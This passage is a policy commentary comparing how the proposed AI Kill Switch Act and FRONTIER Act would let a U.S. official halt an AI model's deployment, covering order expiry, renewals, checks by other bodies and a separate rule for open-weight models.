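Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's bill in the U.S. Congress, a shutdown order would have no expiry date. If the developer asked the secretary of homeland security to reconsider and got no answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The secretary could therefore keep a model off indefinitely by doing nothing, unless a court intervened.

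The FRONTIER Act has a better default, since an order lapses if the secretary does nothing. The secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. But the secretary could renew a final order every 90 days, without limit, by making a new written finding each time. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals would block a model for up to 405 days, and a frontier model would be out of date long before then. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary who oversees the verifiers, but the under secretary could not prevent a renewal.

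Requiring other bodies to agree before a stop on deployment is extended would be safer. The executive could stop deployment alone for the first 14 days, the regulator would have to confirm any extension up to 60 days, and after that the stop would end unless the legislature voted to continue it. An official who wanted to keep a model off the market would have to persuade more people as time went on.

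Open weights need a different rule. If the first stop expired and the developer published the weights, a second stop would come too late. The weights should stay private until the regulator has ruled on the new evidence, with a deadline the developer can enforce in court.
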